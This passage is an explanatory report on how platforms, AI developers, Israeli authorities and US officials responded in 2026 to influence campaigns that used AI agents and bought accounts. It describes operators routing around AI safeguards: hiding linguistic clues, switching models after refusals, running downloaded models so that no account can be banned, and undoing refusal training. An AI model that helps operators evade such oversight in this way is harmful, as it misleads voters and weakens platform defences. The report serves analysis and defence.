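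The purchase also suggests that agents have limits, since IntelEye paid for 10,000 accounts even though its software could supposedly carry out a campaign by itself. It may just have wanted to save time. But Meta wrote in August that scammers still have trouble expanding their online infrastructure because established platforms have long experience of detecting automation. If agents face the same difficulty, ready-made accounts would let them operate in large numbers. Agents also make bought accounts more useful, because one person could not write new comments from 1,000 profiles every day.

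### What the platforms and Israeli authorities did

After the Times article, Meta said it had removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye, but it gave no number or date. Those removals could explain part of the nine-in-ten failure rate, or they could have come later and taken down accounts that still worked. Meta's statement can cover only Facebook and Instagram accounts.

Israeli authorities had begun to act on fake accounts and AI in the election before the article appeared, but none is known to have acted against IntelEye. In July the chair of the Central Elections Committee, Justice Noam Sohlberg, told parties to label election propaganda made with AI. Baz (2026), in *בחירות 2026*, an article for the Israeli media-criticism site The Seventh Eye, reported that Yonatan Urich, a close adviser to Netanyahu, soon posted a series of unlabelled AI-made tweets. The instruction would have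 done little about IntelEye, because Sohlberg addressed it to parties.

The police addressed activity closer to IntelEye's. In mid-August the head of their investigations division, Boaz Balat, wrote to Israeli technology companies that specialise in social media promotion. He warned them against using bots and fake accounts to give a false impression of public support, and said companies that ignored a real suspicion could face legal liability. The Yeshiva World's *ISRAEL POLICE WARNING* (2026) called the letter unusual. According to Turgeman and Wullman, the police also planned to meet the companies. They did not list the recipients, and a dark-web monitoring company may not have been among them.

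The letter went out about a month before the Times article. If IntelEye's agents were still commenting then, the company had received at least a public warning, but the coverage does not give a date for the test.

Israel had no agency in charge of countering foreign influence operations. The state comptroller reported in June that the country was completely unprepared for them and had no national policy on them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns*. Such a policy might not have covered a private Israeli company working on an Israeli election.

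More cases followed the article. On 28 September, *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) reported that FakeReporter had found more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. The profiles promoted the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacked both its rivals and its allies.

The authorities' own removals came mostly in the last week before the vote. The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet deletes online accounts linked to election interference* reported that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had accounts removed over suspected foreign interference. NEWSru.co.il's *Полиция Израиля выявила сеть подозрительных аккаунтов в X, пытавшихся повлиять на выборы* (2026) reported on 25 October, two days before the election, that the police had then found a network of suspicious accounts on X. The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence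 election* reported their removal.

By the eve of the vote, police had taken down two domestic networks. The police admitted they could identify only a fraction of the people behind such manipulation, according to Turgeman (2026), in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*. Bought accounts make those people harder to identify, because the registration details may lead investigators to the seller instead of the person who ran the campaign.

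## What X, TikTok and the AI companies did

The press coverage shows no reply from X or TikTok to the Times. X twice announced that it had removed suspected foreign networks, once before 18 September and once after, but did not link either removal to the reported campaigns. OpenAI banned Russian and Iranian operators from ChatGPT in August and October, apparently over other operations.

A company that doesn't answer a newspaper may still have acted. Platforms delete most fake accounts without announcing it.

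### X

On 27 August, the day Meta published its threat report, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm, a network of about 200,000 fake accounts under common control. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, a Fox Business story by Nitzberg (2026), reports that about 200 of the accounts had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy policy. X also removed the network, according to the headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

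Zhang (2026) pointed out in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X did not explain what the other 199,800 or so accounts were doing. The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. The contractor Two Six Technologies had counted at most about 11,000 active inauthentic Chinese accounts on X, so most of the 200,000 were probably dormant or posting spam that its count left out.

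The accounts X removed may also be only a small part of a larger pool. In January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X tightened its sign-up. He said it used them to flood search results with pornography during political unrest, so that people in China could not find news. If the bot farm's accounts came from that pool, X removed between 2 and 4 percent of the pool.

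The size of the farm also doesn't suggest that agents ran it. In August 2019, years before anyone could have run such a farm with a language model, X, then called Twitter, identified 936 accounts from China that were working against the Hong Kong protest movement and suspended a spam network of about 200,000 more.

The August bot farm looks more like an operation that OpenAI had already exposed than like the Chinese campaign in the Times. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an AI-edited picture of a data center that a probably fake account had posted on X. The operators in that report used ChatGPT, whereas the Times's sources described downloaded Chinese models. The bot farm could still be part of the Times campaign, since nobody has published that campaign's target.

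X made its second announcement on 14 October, 26 days after the Times article and 20 days before the midterm elections. It had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China, according to Grenada Chronicle's *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera story. The accounts had posted and amplified material about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum". X said it found them through its own sweeps and investigations, under its rules against spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

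Two of the three countries also appear in the Times article. But the story gives no number of accounts for each country, no dates of activity and no mention of AI agents. The 13,000 accounts may include Iranian accounts from the campaign in the Times, but X may equally have removed those months earlier or never found them.

X also set out its election rules, which cover false information about how to vote, attempts to suppress turnout, and intimidation. Users can report posts and request a community note, a short correction or explanation attached to the post. These measures would do little about the accounts in the Times article. A fake student from San Diego doesn't break the election rules by sharing anti-Republican memes, so X would have to catch the account under its spam and inauthenticity rules.

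Some suspected Chinese accounts were still active two weeks later. On 30 October the network-analysis firm Graphika reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence campaign, were posing as American voters on X. One appeared to replace an account that had already been removed, according to *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied that China interferes in US elections.

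Another account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture, but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its original owner had sold it. If it was sold, the buyer got an existing audience as well as an old account. IntelEye seems to have bought old accounts without such an audience.

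Graphika flagged only a handful of accounts, so its findings don't show that X's October sweep failed. Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" and called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Agents might help it mimic them better, although the ABC News story doesn't mention agents.

### TikTok

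It isn't clear from the press coverage whether TikTok removed any of the accounts in the Times article. If it did, the details would most likely appear in its reports on covert influence operations. TikTok decided in May 2024 to publish these separately instead of in a broader quarterly report, according to The Day's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024). A spokesperson said this could let the company publish sooner after a removal.

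The early disclosures were detailed enough to make matching possible. The Boston Globe (2024) reported that TikTok removed thousands of accounts belonging to 15 operations in the first four months of 2024. One operation consisted of 16 accounts based in China, with about 110,000 followers, that promoted Communist Party policies. Some impersonated celebrities or popular creators to build an audience.

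Most of the covert operations in that period came from the same country as their audience. One of the largest, with more than 2 million followers, was a pro-Ukraine campaign aimed at Ukrainians, according to The Day. IntelEye's accounts would have fitted this pattern, as an Israeli company was commenting on an Israeli election.

TikTok also reports such networks to the European Commission. The Irish Times' *TikTok discovers ‘covert influence operation’ targeting Ireland* (2023) used those filings to describe a network of 72 accounts with 94,743 followers that posted divisive material for Irish users. A similar entry for the Iranian campaign would let researchers compare its audience and size with those of the network Meta removed.

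TikTok's much larger totals for fake accounts can't serve that purpose. It removed 147,716,518 of them in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. All 10,000 accounts that IntelEye says it bought, across four platforms, would be less than 0.01 percent of that figure. TikTok gave both kinds of number before the 2025 Philippine midterm election, when it shut three covert influence networks and removed more than a million fake or spam accounts, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

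An outside test gives some reason to think that TikTok's defences are comparatively strong. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, tested how many inauthentic comments would appear under advertisements on each platform. None appeared on TikTok. About 25 percent of the expected number appeared on X, and 340 percent appeared on Instagram after 72 hours. The test is relevant because IntelEye's agents also left comments to boost engagement, but it did not measure how well TikTok resists agents. TikTok may also have had no such comments because the suppliers were poor at reaching it.

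NATO StratCom COE also found that TikTok was the only platform to publish detailed information on covert influence operations in the period the centre studied. That probably does not hold for 2026, when Meta published two long threat reports.

### What outsiders can check

The companies released very different amounts of evidence. The table includes an older TikTok case to show what that company's disclosures contain.

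| Company and date of disclosure | What it removed | Whom it blamed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 23 May 2024 | 16 accounts with about 110,000 followers | Operators based in China | Size, audience and themes, as TikTok described them |
| OpenAI, 25 August 2026 | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts | Operators "very likely" in Russia | The front organisation's website, sample posts and named Telegram channels |
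| Meta, 27 August 2026 | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts | Actors in Iran | The description of the personas and follower numbers; Meta also publishes threat indicators for its cases |
| X, 27 August 2026 | A bot farm of about 200,000 accounts | Suspected Chinese operators | Very little about most of the accounts, whose use X did not explain |
| OpenAI, 8 October 2026 | ChatGPT accounts behind two operations | Operators from Russia and Iran | The named front organisation and its published work |
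| X, 14 October 2026 | More than 13,000 accounts in three networks | Operations linked to Iran, Russia and China | The overall total, with no breakdown by country in the press account |

X reported the largest numbers but gave outsiders the least help in checking them. Someone who doubts Meta's description can use its threat indicators to look for traces on other services, but can do very little with X's figure of 13,000 accounts. X may have good reasons for withholding details, since operators also read these announcements, but outsiders have to take its attribution on trust.

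Even the fuller disclosures leave out important evidence. OpenAI can show a public post and say that ChatGPT wrote it, but it keeps the records that prove this private. Meta also keeps most of its evidence for the operators' location private.

### How OpenAI found a fake institute

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can see what each account asked for and what the model produced, and can look for other accounts making related requests. This may let it see a campaign being prepared before anything appears on a social network.

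OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, describes operators who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English. They told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. These precautions might have fooled readers of the comments, but OpenAI had the Russian instructions in its records.

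Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI found the posts on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. One user of the banned accounts had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about politics in Germany, the United States and other countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. Those requests linked the channels to the same operators, which would have been much harder to do from the channels alone.

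Most of the institute's operation did not involve ChatGPT. Its website claimed experts such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and it ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article co-written by Kate Hooper, which the website credited to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Another page called Germany's former "traffic light" government "the Svetofor coalition", probably because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated.

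OpenAI reported that typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. It could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to some real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

Closing the ChatGPT accounts did not delete anything the operators had already posted, so removing those posts was up to the platforms. Meta reported on 27 August that information from OpenAI had led it to the network on Meta's services, where the institute had only a few hundred followers. OpenAI could see the requests for text, while Meta could see the accounts that published it and the connections between them, so a ban by either company alone would not have covered both.

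### What other hosted cases revealed

OpenAI's June report described an operation that probably originated in China. Its operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. They also had it polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. A social network might notice the automated logins, but it would not normally see the work reports.

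OpenAI made its next disclosure on 8 October, 20 days after the Times article. Staff of a Russian operation had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operation ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, wrote that the operation had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Those researchers seem to have produced much of what the organisation published, rather than ChatGPT.

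The Iranian operation used seven fake Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also describes mass commenting by this operation. The operation is probably separate from the Iranian campaign in the Times, whose personas were ordinary Americans and whose operators reportedly used a downloaded model. The same organisation could have run both, but no public evidence shows that.

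When OpenAI compared the methods used in these campaigns, planting false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than spreading them through fake social media accounts, NPR reported. If that holds more generally, a single fake journalist who convinces an editor may be more effective than many agents posting comments.

Meta also hosts AI models, and it monitors its assistant, Meta AI, for attempts to use it for hacking. Over about a month, nearly 92 percent of the requests its filter flagged involved developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of software flaws. Only about 1 percent involved evading detection. Meta interpreted this to mean that most of these users were still at an early stage. They could also have used another company's model for the later stages, which Meta would not see. Meta cautioned that what it observes depends on "where and how we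 look".

### Where a ban stops working

A banned operator can open another account or switch models. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan influence campaigns. ChatGPT refused some requests, but related work continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more operators seemed to be using several models. One returning operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video generators.

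An operator whose ChatGPT account is closed can still use a program that ChatGPT wrote to log in to social media accounts, because the program runs without ChatGPT. The operator can no longer use the closed account to ask for improvements.

With an open-weight model on private hardware, there is no user account to ban. If the people behind the Burke Institute had written their comments this way, OpenAI would not have seen their Russian instructions or their requests for Telegram summaries. Investigators could still have found the copied articles and the odd translation. But someone would have had to suspect the website first, and its link to the Telegram channels might have stayed hidden.

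OpenAI might still notice a campaign that runs its agents on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek if the team also uses ChatGPT for code or for reports to its superiors, as other operators have done. OpenAI wouldn't need to see any of the campaign's posts. But this depends on careless staff, since a downloaded model can write the reports too.

"Private hardware" can also include rented servers, whose owner could cut off the operator but might not look at what the operator runs. If the operator uses DeepSeek through the developer's own online service, DeepSeek can ban the account, just as OpenAI can. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had worked "with DeepSeek", but that phrase doesn't show how IntelEye ran the model.

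### What DeepSeek could do, and what researchers propose

Press accounts of the Times article include no reply from DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. Developers can do the most to limit misuse before they release a model.

Extra refusal training would not stop a determined operator, who can undo it. DeepSeek could also supply filters with the model. Meta has published several free ones, including Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. These help a business that wants to prevent abuse, but an operator planning an influence campaign has no reason to install them.

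Keeping the weights private would preserve control over the next model. It would also deny that model to everyone with a legitimate reason to run it themselves, and operators could keep using the old version or a competitor's. Requests for influence work are also harder to block than requests for malware, because a political comment from a student in San Diego is ordinary text, and a model can't detect whether a real student will post it.

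*Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls for a visual counter-messaging campaign by the US government and the platforms, labels on state-sponsored posts, and AI agents that look for propaganda networks. The agents would flag accounts based on their position in a network of users, and people would review the flagged accounts.

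The proposals come from a study of about 9,000 posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network whose data outsiders can collect freely. The researchers followed 19 accounts from 28 February to 31 March 2026, well before the Times article. The accounts were spread across 15 communities with few links to one another, which makes such accounts hard for a platform to identify in large numbers.

The study also shows the main difficulty with its own proposals. The researchers chose accounts that resembled known Iranian operations in behaviour and messages, but they say this doesn't prove Iran ran them. A platform would need stronger evidence before labelling a post as state-sponsored. Opposition to the war is a particularly poor clue, because 61 percent of Americans disapproved of the war in a poll the study cites. A detector that relied heavily on that message would flag many real people.

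## What US officials and Congress said and did

US intelligence agencies traced the campaigns, and officials described them anonymously to the Times. Meta, not the government, removed the Iranian accounts. In October, senior Democrats pressed technology companies for stronger election safeguards and received a classified report on foreign influence. The public accounts of both events don't mention AI agents or the Times article.

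### What the unnamed officials said

The officials mostly talked about how much work AI had taken over. The Jerusalem Post reported them as saying that AI let the operators run campaigns on a scale that real users could not have reached. Anadolu Agency reported that campaigns also became much faster and needed little human involvement. Al Bayan reported that security officials were worried that AI had moved beyond producing pictures and posts.

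The claim about scale fits IntelEye's thousand or so working accounts better than the 35 in the Iranian network that Meta removed.

The outlets also disagree about which safeguards the operators defeated. The Jerusalem Post mentions safeguards "designed to verify users", which sounds like a platform's sign-up checks. Al Bayan describes limits inside the AI systems. The difference matters because an operator who removes a model's refusals still has to get past any phone verification Instagram requires.

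The Times did not report which agencies these officials worked for or whether their superiors had approved the conversations. The conversations may have been a deliberate government warning, since agencies sometimes brief reporters anonymously to publicise a finding without a formal statement. The officials may instead have been leaking, in which case the government may have preferred to say nothing.

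### Who removed the Iranian accounts

Meta announced the removal on 27 August, three weeks before the Times article. Al Bayan credited US intelligence in its headline, but the press coverage describes only an effort to trace the campaigns. Tracing a network identifies who runs it, but a platform still has to remove the accounts.

US agencies have gone further in other cases. In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used the domains to create email addresses for registering accounts, and software with AI features to invent the accounts' supposed owners. The FBI led the operation and had court orders, but X itself took the accounts offline, suspending them for breaking its rules.

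The coverage describes no comparable seizure in the Iranian case.

### How a warning travels

A platform and an intelligence agency see different parts of the same campaign. For example, the FBI might search a server rented by Iranian operators and find a list of Instagram usernames. The FBI would need Meta to delete those accounts. Meta could also check which other accounts share their devices or connections, but without the list it might never have noticed the first ones.

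The list reaches Meta only if someone in government passes it on. The FBI traditionally did most of this, because it investigates foreign agents inside the United States and can share information with companies. Agencies that collect intelligence abroad usually had to clear a secret finding for release first, so that the warning did not reveal how they got it. Under a 2024 Justice Department procedure, the FBI was supposed to share information about foreign operations and let the company decide what to do about the accounts.

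Companies and researchers can also warn a platform directly, as OpenAI did with the Russian network that Meta removed. They don't need government permission, and nobody can reasonably mistake their warning for a government order.

Meta shared information about the Iranian network with US law enforcement, but its spokesperson did not say what the information was. Investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of private messages, but a platform can freely point them to public posts and explain how a network operates.

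These contacts had been interrupted before. Meta said in November 2023 that federal agencies had stopped sharing tips about foreign election interference that July, after a judge restricted officials' contacts with platforms. The agencies started sharing them again in 2024.

Telling the public is a separate decision. Meta can publish whatever it finds on its own services. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, can declassify and release a finding, and the FBI can announce its own. On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, the director's office, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement on Russian influence efforts. Warner cited it in a March 2026 letter to technology companies. Readers could see which agencies stood behind that statement, but they can't see which stand behind the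 claims in the Times article.

Members of Congress who receive classified briefings are much less free to speak publicly. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described one way around this in NPR's *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim foreign meddling* (2026). If the president announced an Iranian operation on Election Day, Himes could say on television that he had received no such briefing, without revealing anything he had learned in secret.

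### The cuts of 2025

Within eight months of taking office in January 2025, the Trump administration had closed or cut back four offices that dealt with foreign influence.

| Office | Its part in the work | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and passed leads to platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
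| CISA's election teams | Helped state and local officials protect elections, and earlier worked on false claims about voting | CISA put staff on leave in February 2025, paused its election work for a review, and ended support for a warning network that election offices used |
| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Tracked and exposed foreign propaganda, mainly aimed at audiences abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 |
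| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the office of the director of national intelligence | Combined the spy agencies' findings and coordinated decisions about warning targets or the public | Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced in August 2025 that she would fold its main functions into other units |

An office's work can continue elsewhere after it closes. FBI agents can still investigate an Iranian network as a counterintelligence case, and analysts at other offices can still write about it. But a company that used to call the task force needs a new contact, and an agency with a secret lead has to work out again who may release it.

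#### The administration's reason

The administration presented the cuts as a defence of free speech. In an executive order on his first day back in office, President Trump accused his predecessor's officials of pressing social media companies to suppress views they disliked. The order barred federal employees from any conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech. Rubio said his department's office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans. In her memo disbanding the FBI task force, Bondi also cited the need to free resources for more pressing priorities.

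The fear of pressure has some basis, because a company that depends on the government for contracts, merger approvals or lenient regulation may take a polite request as a threat. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to a congressional committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company for months to remove certain posts about COVID-19. He said that the pressure was wrong and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it.

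Officials can also mistake Americans for foreign agents. If the FBI sent Meta a list based on political content, some of the names could belong to citizens who have a right to their opinions.

#### The critics' reply

Critics of the cuts, including Democrats in Congress and state election officials, replied that the government had dismantled defences against foreign deception to solve a different problem. Zuckerberg had complained about the White House and pandemic posts. The FBI task force mainly shared leads about covert foreign operators, and a person in Tehran posing as a San Diego student is not exercising an American's right to free speech.

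They also pointed out that the companies could say no. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out a case about such contacts because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their losses. The majority noted that platforms had often used their own judgment. But the court did not rule that every contact was lawful, so each side could still claim the law supported its position.

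State officials had more practical worries. *Trump is dismantling election security networks. State officials are alarmed* (Ortega, 2025), a CNN story, begins with a hoax on Election Day in South Portland, Maine, where a false report of a possible shooting sent police to a community centre as people arrived to vote. A shared warning network makes it much easier for a town clerk who gets such a call to find out quickly, as they need to, whether other towns are getting them too.

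The critics have the better argument about agent-run foreign accounts. Closing the offices removed the danger of government pressure on platforms, but it also removed much of the system for passing on legitimate tips. Written rules could deal with that danger instead, for example by limiting tips to technical evidence of foreign control and later publishing how many were sent.

### What was left by autumn 2026

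In the Iranian case, the cuts did not stop Meta from carrying out its takedown or contacting law enforcement. They could have had more effect on X or TikTok, where a government tip might have led to accounts the platform had missed, but there is no public evidence of such a failure.

On 10 June, well before the Times article, Warner and two other Democratic senators, Alex Padilla of California and Gary Peters of Michigan, wrote to administration officials about weak election security preparations and poor coordination with Congress and election officials. The announcement from Warner's office, *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026), also mentions officials' unsupported claims about flaws in voting systems.

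In early September, Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle of New York also asked the Department of Homeland Security why it had not distributed election security funds of more than $39.6 million. Congress had approved the money in April, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026). They wanted state and local officials to have help against cyberattacks and disinformation. The money could have helped an election office respond to a false rumour spread by fake accounts, but it would not have paid Meta or X to find those accounts.

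Himes told reporters on 21 October that Congress had also not received the intelligence reports on foreign election meddling that the law requires 120, 60 and 30 days before an election. For a vote on 3 November, those deadlines fell on 6 July, 4 September and 4 October. The second was eight days after Meta disclosed the Iranian network, and the third was 16 days after the Times article, so either report could have given Congress an official account of the case.

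The first deadline was missed nine days before the 15 July confirmation hearing of Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, so he was not responsible for it. Himes said Clayton provided a required classified summary when he took office. Himes and Warner both reported better access under Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Lawmakers can find it easier to reach an official who still owes them reports. Clayton's office did not immediately answer NPR's request for comment.

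### The letter to 25 companies

By 20 October, four senior Democrats had written to technology companies about their election safeguards. They were Warner and Himes, the top Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, and Padilla and Morelle, the top Democrats on the committees that oversee elections. They urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work in the last days before the vote, according to the opening of Padilla's press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

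The lawmakers accused the companies of "backsliding". According to DiMolfetta's (2026) summary in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, they asked social media platforms and AI developers to do more against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Neither that summary nor the opening of the press release mentions AI agents or the Times's findings, but the request about foreign influence would cover an Iranian network whether people or agents ran it.

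Warner was blunter with reporters on 21 October. He called his letter to 25 of the largest technology companies "fairly testy" and said they had "hugely failed" to keep a promise to remove or clearly label AI-made election fakes. Belmore (2026) reported the remarks in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, for The Alexandria Brief, a local news site in Virginia. Warner was himself running for re-election in the vote he was discussing.

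The promise was probably the accord that technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They agreed to work on detecting and labelling deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but the accord did not require them to remove all of it. Warner followed up with letters to every signatory in May 2024 and to 17 companies on 16 March 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The 2026 letter listed measures for AI developers and platforms and urged them to work with civil society and with state and local election officials.

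The 17 companies included Meta, TikTok's US business, OpenAI and xAI, which had taken over X the year before. DeepSeek was not among them. The list suited a letter about deepfakes, since those companies either make the tools or distribute the results, but the letter had much less influence over an agent running on a downloaded Chinese model.

Labels would also do little about the central deception in these campaigns. Readers would learn from an accurate label that a meme was made with AI, but not that it was posted by an Iranian operator posing as a designer in Atlanta.

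Democrats were in the minority in October and could only request answers. They gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology inquiries that lawmakers have promised, including a category for platforms and elections. A committee could subpoena Meta for the date it removed each network, or X for the number of Iranian accounts among the 13,000 it suspended.

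### The October briefing

On 20 October, Clayton's office sent Congress a classified report on foreign meddling. Warner and Himes described it to reporters the next day but could give only a rough outline of its contents. They called it a "grabbag" of intelligence, according to NPR.

| Country | How Warner and Himes described its efforts | What the Times reported about its use of agents |
|---|---|---|
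| Russia | Attacks on Democrats and a broad effort to spread chaos and distrust of voting machines | Not one of the four operators |
| China | Selective work, often on local races or smaller issues and often involving Chinese nationals | Tested agents, with no known target |
| Iran | More anti-Trump, and probably more interested in disruption in Europe | Fake Americans with an anti-Republican line |
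| North Korea | Among the countries making influence efforts, with no detail | Not one of the four operators |

The lawmakers focused mainly on Russia, whereas the officials who spoke to the Times were most worried about Iran. The officials were describing a new technique, while the lawmakers were describing overall efforts to influence an election two weeks away. Meta had also removed the main Iranian network by then, so it may no longer have belonged in an account of current efforts.

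Himes called Moscow's conduct "the same old, same old", according to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, a Reuters story published by KSL. This suggests he had not seen a striking change in Russian methods, although he was probably speaking more about the messages than the software. Warner noted news reports of AI-made fake advertisements against two Democratic Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff in Georgia. Reuters does not say who made the advertisements, so they are not evidence of a Russian operation.

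NPR, Reuters and The Record, which covered the briefing in detail, did not report either lawmaker mentioning AI agents or the Times's findings, though the classified report may have covered them. China's embassy in Washington rejected Himes's remarks about Chinese efforts as a false allegation.

Both lawmakers distinguished influence, which means trying to change what voters think, from interference, which means tampering with voter rolls, machines or counts. Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, a story for The Record, that they said no country was trying to hack election systems or change votes. All four campaigns in the Times article count as influence under this distinction.

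The distinction also had a political purpose, because Warner and Himes feared that Trump would claim foreign interference to dispute a Democratic victory. They had asked Clayton and CIA director John Ratcliffe to be reachable on Election Day. The White House replied that Trump had done more than any other president for free and fair elections. Earlier that month, Trump had said he would accept the result, "but we don't want cheating".

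Suspicion in both parties makes it harder for officials to warn the public about a real campaign. Many Republicans worry that government warnings about online influence could lead to censorship. By October, some leading Democrats suspected that an announcement about Iran could be used as an excuse to reject the vote. Both sides would find a warning easier to believe if Meta or outside researchers could check the evidence behind it.

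### What Republicans said and did

Republican involvement is easier to find before the Times article than after it, and it mostly concerned AI in general. On 13 May Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the heads of seven AI companies, giving them 30 days to explain how they would keep political bias and false election information from reaching voters, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. They were concerned about chatbots giving wrong answers to voters who ask about candidates, which is a different problem from Iranian AI agents commenting on Instagram, where voters may not know that AI is involved.

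A letter published by the Office of Representative Mike Lawler a few months before the midterms urged federal agencies to prepare together for AI-driven threats to the election and to develop ways of monitoring and reducing them. The signatories also wanted "deeper engagement" with the major AI companies on their safeguards and testing. That request is in tension with the 2025 cuts. Lawler is a Republican, and his party's administration had closed offices partly to stop improper contacts between agencies and technology companies over election threats.

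In October Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, arranged another election security briefing for the following week. Warner said his Senate committee would push for a similar session. Matishak does not connect Crawford's briefing to the Times article.

### Sanctions, charges and bills

The coverage of the Times article mentions no sanctions, criminal charges or bills aimed at the four campaigns. Charges often come long after an operation, and prosecutors can keep them sealed, so an investigation could still be under way.

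On 31 December 2024, the Treasury Department sanctioned an Iranian organisation and a Russian one over attempts to influence that year's US election. It said the Russian group had built its own server for AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block its work. The Times article described a similar problem nearly two years later. The sanctions let the government name the group and freeze any property it had in the United States, but they could not shut down the server.

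Prosecutors have also charged foreign operators whom they could not arrest. In 2021 they indicted two Iranians over a campaign to intimidate and influence American voters in 2020. Such charges rarely lead to a trial, but they make names and evidence public.

Bondi's February 2025 memo also limited criminal charges under the main foreign-agent laws to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Those laws are mostly useful against people who work for a foreign government inside the United States. They would matter more if an Iranian or Chinese operation had paid an American to help than if everyone involved was abroad.

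In February 2025, Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Darin LaHood of Illinois, had already introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal government devices because of fears about data reaching China. The bill would not have affected the Iranian campaign because it covered only those devices.

### Assessing the midterms

The classified report of 20 October, two weeks before the vote, is the latest official assessment whose contents officials or lawmakers have described publicly. It can't show what happened in the last days of the campaign or how many people any operation reached.

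An executive order that Trump signed in 2018 requires the director of national intelligence to assess foreign interference within 45 days after a federal election. If the order still applies, the assessment is due by 18 December 2026. The order defines interference more broadly than Himes did and includes covert or deceptive attempts to influence voters, so it would cover the fake Americans on Instagram.

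The public may have to wait longer. The intelligence agencies did not release a declassified version of their assessment of the 2022 midterms until December 2023, 13 months after the vote. Even a full public assessment might not cover whether the agents changed anyone's mind, because intelligence agencies usually report what foreign governments tried to do without assessing the effect on votes.

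## How platforms find networks of fake accounts

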